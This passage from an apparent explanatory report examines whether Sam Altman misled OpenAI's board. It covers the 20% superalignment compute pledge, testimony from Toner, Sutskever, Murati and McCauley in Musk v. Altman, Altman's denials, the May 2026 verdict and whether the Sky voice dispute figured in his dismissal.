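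The New Yorker later put the team's actual share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. Tech Brew gives no reply from OpenAI to the figure. Whether this broke the promise depends on the missing schedule. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The New Yorker's figure is well below the first two. It would fit the third, but OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, before the bulk would have been due.

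OpenAI eventually answered questions about the pledge. In a July 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five senators asked whether the company would honor the 20% and, if not, what percentage it was providing. Kwon replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise, which he said covered safety-related research over multiple years, NDTV reported. He added that OpenAI had always intended it for safety work across the company, not for a specific team. Altman made the same point on X.

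The 2023 announcement supports Kwon and Altman's claim that the pledge was not for one team alone. OpenAI called the superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. However, the pledge's stated purpose was to solve the problem of controlling superintelligent AI, which is much narrower than the general safety research Kwon and Altman described. Safety research can include making current products behave well, and counting all of it would make 20% far easier to reach.

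Read literally, the pledge gives OpenAI until July 2027 to deliver the computing power. When the New Yorker asked to speak with researchers working on existential safety, the field the pledge was meant to fund, a company representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

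## What former directors and executives have said since

On 28 May 2024, eight days after Johansson's statement, Helen Toner gave the first detailed public explanation of why the board had fired Altman. Two days earlier, she and Tasha McCauley had criticized OpenAI's governance in an Economist article, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*.

Speaking on a podcast, The TED AI Show, Toner said that Altman had spent years withholding information from the directors, misrepresenting what was going on at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board", Fortune reported. She said she could not share every example but gave three, which PYMNTS also listed:

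- The directors had no notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter.
- Altman did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company.
- On multiple occasions he gave them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

The first two are specific omissions. The third is an accusation of false statements, which is the closest to lying, but Toner did not say which statements were false.

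OpenAI answered press questions with a prepared statement. Its position since March had been that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

Toner wrote that she had recorded the interview "a few weeks ago", so she probably gave her examples before Johansson complained, and not in response to the Sky dispute. The examples support Salib's claim that the directors had doubted Altman's candor about safety. WilmerHale's finding that product safety had not prompted the dismissal is compatible with this claim, since a director can object to a false account of a safety process without believing that the product is dangerous.

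Toner later described the ChatGPT launch a little differently under oath. According to *Business Insider*, quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she first heard of it when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. In both accounts, the board had no warning. Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, supported Toner on this point, so the launch is the best corroborated of the three examples.

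### Sutskever's memo

The directors had a much longer list of allegations before they fired Altman. In autumn 2023, Ilya Sutskever sent a 52-page memo to the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. On the first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever believed the board should fire Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

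In a sworn pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever explained how he had put the memo together. In the parts published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said that one or more of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for screenshots to support what he was telling them. Most or all of the screenshots he used came from Murati.

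Sutskever had checked little of what Murati told him. He wrote in his memo that the startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Murati had told him this, citing a conversation with Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He also did not speak to Jason Kwon or Diane Yoon about the episodes involving them. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He recommended in the memo that the directors talk to certain people, including Bob McGrew, but he did not know whether they had.

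At least one of his examples was firsthand. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, who later became chief scientist, conflicting things about how the company would be run. But Altman could have done this out of indecision or a wish to please both.

Sutskever did not renounce the memo. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and now regarded secondhand information as a reason to investigate further. He also called the board inexperienced and the process before the dismissal "rushed", which fits WilmerHale's criticism of the directors' haste.

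Sutskever's examples in the published parts of the deposition mostly concern what Altman told his executives, whereas the board's charge concerned what he told the board. The examples bear on that charge more directly than Altman's dealings with Johansson do, because directors rely on executives to find out what is happening inside a company. But they still support the charge only by inference.

### The New Yorker investigation

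In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in The New Yorker. Farrow said they had interviewed more than 100 people and obtained over 200 pages of documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*.

A second set of internal records seems to be the most important addition to the evidence on Altman's candor. Farrow and Marantz drew on memos by several OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who later left to co-found Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

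Amodei's notes matter because he left OpenAI years before Sutskever wrote to the board, so he probably did not depend on Murati's account of 2023. But he also had interests of his own. Sutskever wrote in his memo that Amodei had once wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Greg Brockman fired, and faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting those terms. Amodei now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors.

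### The testimony in Musk v. Altman

Musk co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He sued Altman, Brockman and the company in 2024, claiming they had betrayed its charitable purpose for profit. The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk's lawyers spent a lot of time on Altman's candor with his directors to persuade jurors not to trust him, although the jury did not have to rule on that issue.

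In a video deposition shown to the jury, Helen Toner said the board had talked of "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause", according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and candor and his resistance to the board's oversight. She also cited what she called his "manipulation of board processes" and complaints from two senior executives about his management.

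Toner backed this general judgment with particular events. Local News Matters (2026) reported her testimony that Altman told the board GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released in November 2023, did not need a safety review. She also said the directors had learned that Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies had set up to review risky models before release. "I was used to the board not being informed about things," she said.

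Toner also had a personal dispute with Altman. In October 2023, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, she co-wrote a paper that mentioned criticism of the company's safeguards, and Altman raised the paper with her. Sutskever testified that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had at one point supported removing her from the board. Her own seat had recently been in question when she voted to fire Altman, which is a reason to check her account against other evidence. Such evidence is available for the ChatGPT launch.

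Sutskever also recalled that the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic in the days after the dismissal, and that Toner was the most supportive. He did not know whether she or Anthropic made first contact, and the talks ended quickly. Because they took place after the vote, they are not evidence of why she voted to dismiss Altman.

Tasha McCauley testified, also by video, that the directors had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies and resistance to oversight. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to Piedmont Exedra. She had also heard that other people at the company were copying his dishonesty. These claims are general, and the last is hearsay. More specifically, according to a trial report carried by SarkariForms, she accused Altman of dishonesty about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo and of misstating the legal department's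 position.

Mira Murati's main complaint was that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that she said he had undermined her and was sometimes deceptive with her and others. According to Futurism, she also said Altman had incorrectly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board.

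Murati nevertheless wanted Altman to stay as chief executive. In November 2023 she pressed the directors for a better justification for firing him, and she feared that the company would fall apart. Her support for him makes it harder to dismiss her testimony as the complaint of someone who had always wanted him gone, although she has since founded her own AI company. It also suggests that she did not think the contents of Sutskever's memo required firing him, even though she was its main source.

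On 11 May, Ilya Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written the memo and its line about lying. He said he signed the letter for Altman's return to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, so when he publicly expressed regret in 2023, he apparently regretted the consequences and had not changed his mind about Altman's honesty. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reported that he estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion. He has founded a rival company, but he also has a great deal to lose if OpenAI does badly.

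Shivon Zilis, who left the board before Altman's dismissal, said the board had voiced "extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT without telling the directors. She was also uneasy about a proposed deal to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. This is weaker evidence that Altman lacked candor, because both men had disclosed their interests and did not vote. She seems to have objected to the deal itself, which she thought speculative. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him.

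### How much the GPT-4 Turbo claim adds

The GPT-4 Turbo allegation is the most useful of these for testing the board's charge, because it concerns something Altman reportedly said and a fact that someone could check. Four people also mentioned it in their evidence, though their accounts were not all independent.

Sutskever knew about the matter only through Murati. His memo had a section, illustrated with her screenshots, accusing Altman of lying to her about Kwon's view of the safety review. By October 2025 Sutskever had admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it. McCauley received the memo, so she may have been repeating what she read in it.

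The remaining accounts are Murati's, of what Altman told her, and Toner's, of what he told the directors. Toner's fits the board's charge best. If both women remember correctly, Altman gave the board and a senior executive wrong information about a safety procedure in the weeks before he was fired. It is still unclear whether he knew it was wrong, since he could have misunderstood legal advice or relied on a careless summary of it.

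The trial did not clear this up. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released the model without a review and falsely told others that none was necessary. Schizer, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, said that no board could accept this. His opinion about a hypothetical was not evidence that Altman had done either thing.

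### Altman's answers under oath

Altman testified on 12 May. Molo began by asking whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman said he believed so. Molo then said that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had accused Altman under oath of lying or misleading people. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

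SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Altman attributed his dismissal to "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and denied having created a toxic culture of lying. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said. California Insider quoted him as saying that he felt bad about the misunderstandings but that deception "was never my intent".

Molo also asked Altman whether he always told the truth. Altman said he typically did but had told the occasional lie, according to Daily Journal. Most people could say the same, so the admission has little bearing on what he told his directors.

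Altman said of candor, the board's stated reason for removing him, "I do have doubts that was the full reason." He pointed out that the directors had asked him to come back the next morning. WilmerHale concluded that the announcement gave the board's reasons accurately, which counts against that doubt. But Toner's testimony partly supports him, since she also listed his management and his resistance to oversight as reasons. Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with him. So candor could have been one of several real reasons.

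Altman's denial and the directors' accusation are also partly compatible. He denied *trying* to deceive the board, and a chief executive can leave directors badly informed through haste, without meaning to. Toner's claim that he lied outright does conflict with his denial.

Altman's reported answers were mostly as general as the questions. He rejected the witnesses' descriptions of him, but the press accounts of his testimony do not include a detailed reply on GPT-4 Turbo or the ChatGPT launch. He was more specific about money. When Molo challenged his 2023 statement to a Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI, Altman confirmed that he had an indirect interest through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He said he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and stepped aside from decisions where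 appropriate, but that does not settle Toner's complaint about the Startup Fund.

### The verdict

On 18 May 2026 the jury found for Altman and OpenAI because Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

The verdict therefore did not decide whether Altman had misled his board. Even a ruling on the substance would have been about OpenAI's charitable obligations, and jurors could have decided that either way without deciding whether to believe Altman or his former directors. An appeal is also unlikely to settle the question, because it would first have to deal with the time limit.

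### Whether Sky was part of the board's case

Sky does not appear in Toner's examples, the published parts of Sutskever's deposition or the press accounts of the testimony described above. Molo questioned Altman about complaints from several stages of his career, but the press accounts do not mention Johansson. This absence is not conclusive, because news reports leave out most of what witnesses say and the published deposition covers only some of the memo's 52 pages.

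The directors could have known that Altman had approached Johansson, since he did so at least two months before they fired him, but no testimony or document described here shows that they did. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that few people at OpenAI knew. Murati is the most obvious person to have told the directors, because she made the decisions about ChatGPT's voices and supplied most of Sutskever's screenshots, but she may not have known either.

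Even a fully informed director would have had little to object to about the Sky voice in November 2023, because Altman's second approach to Scarlett Johansson, his post "her" and the company's incomplete blog post all came six months later.
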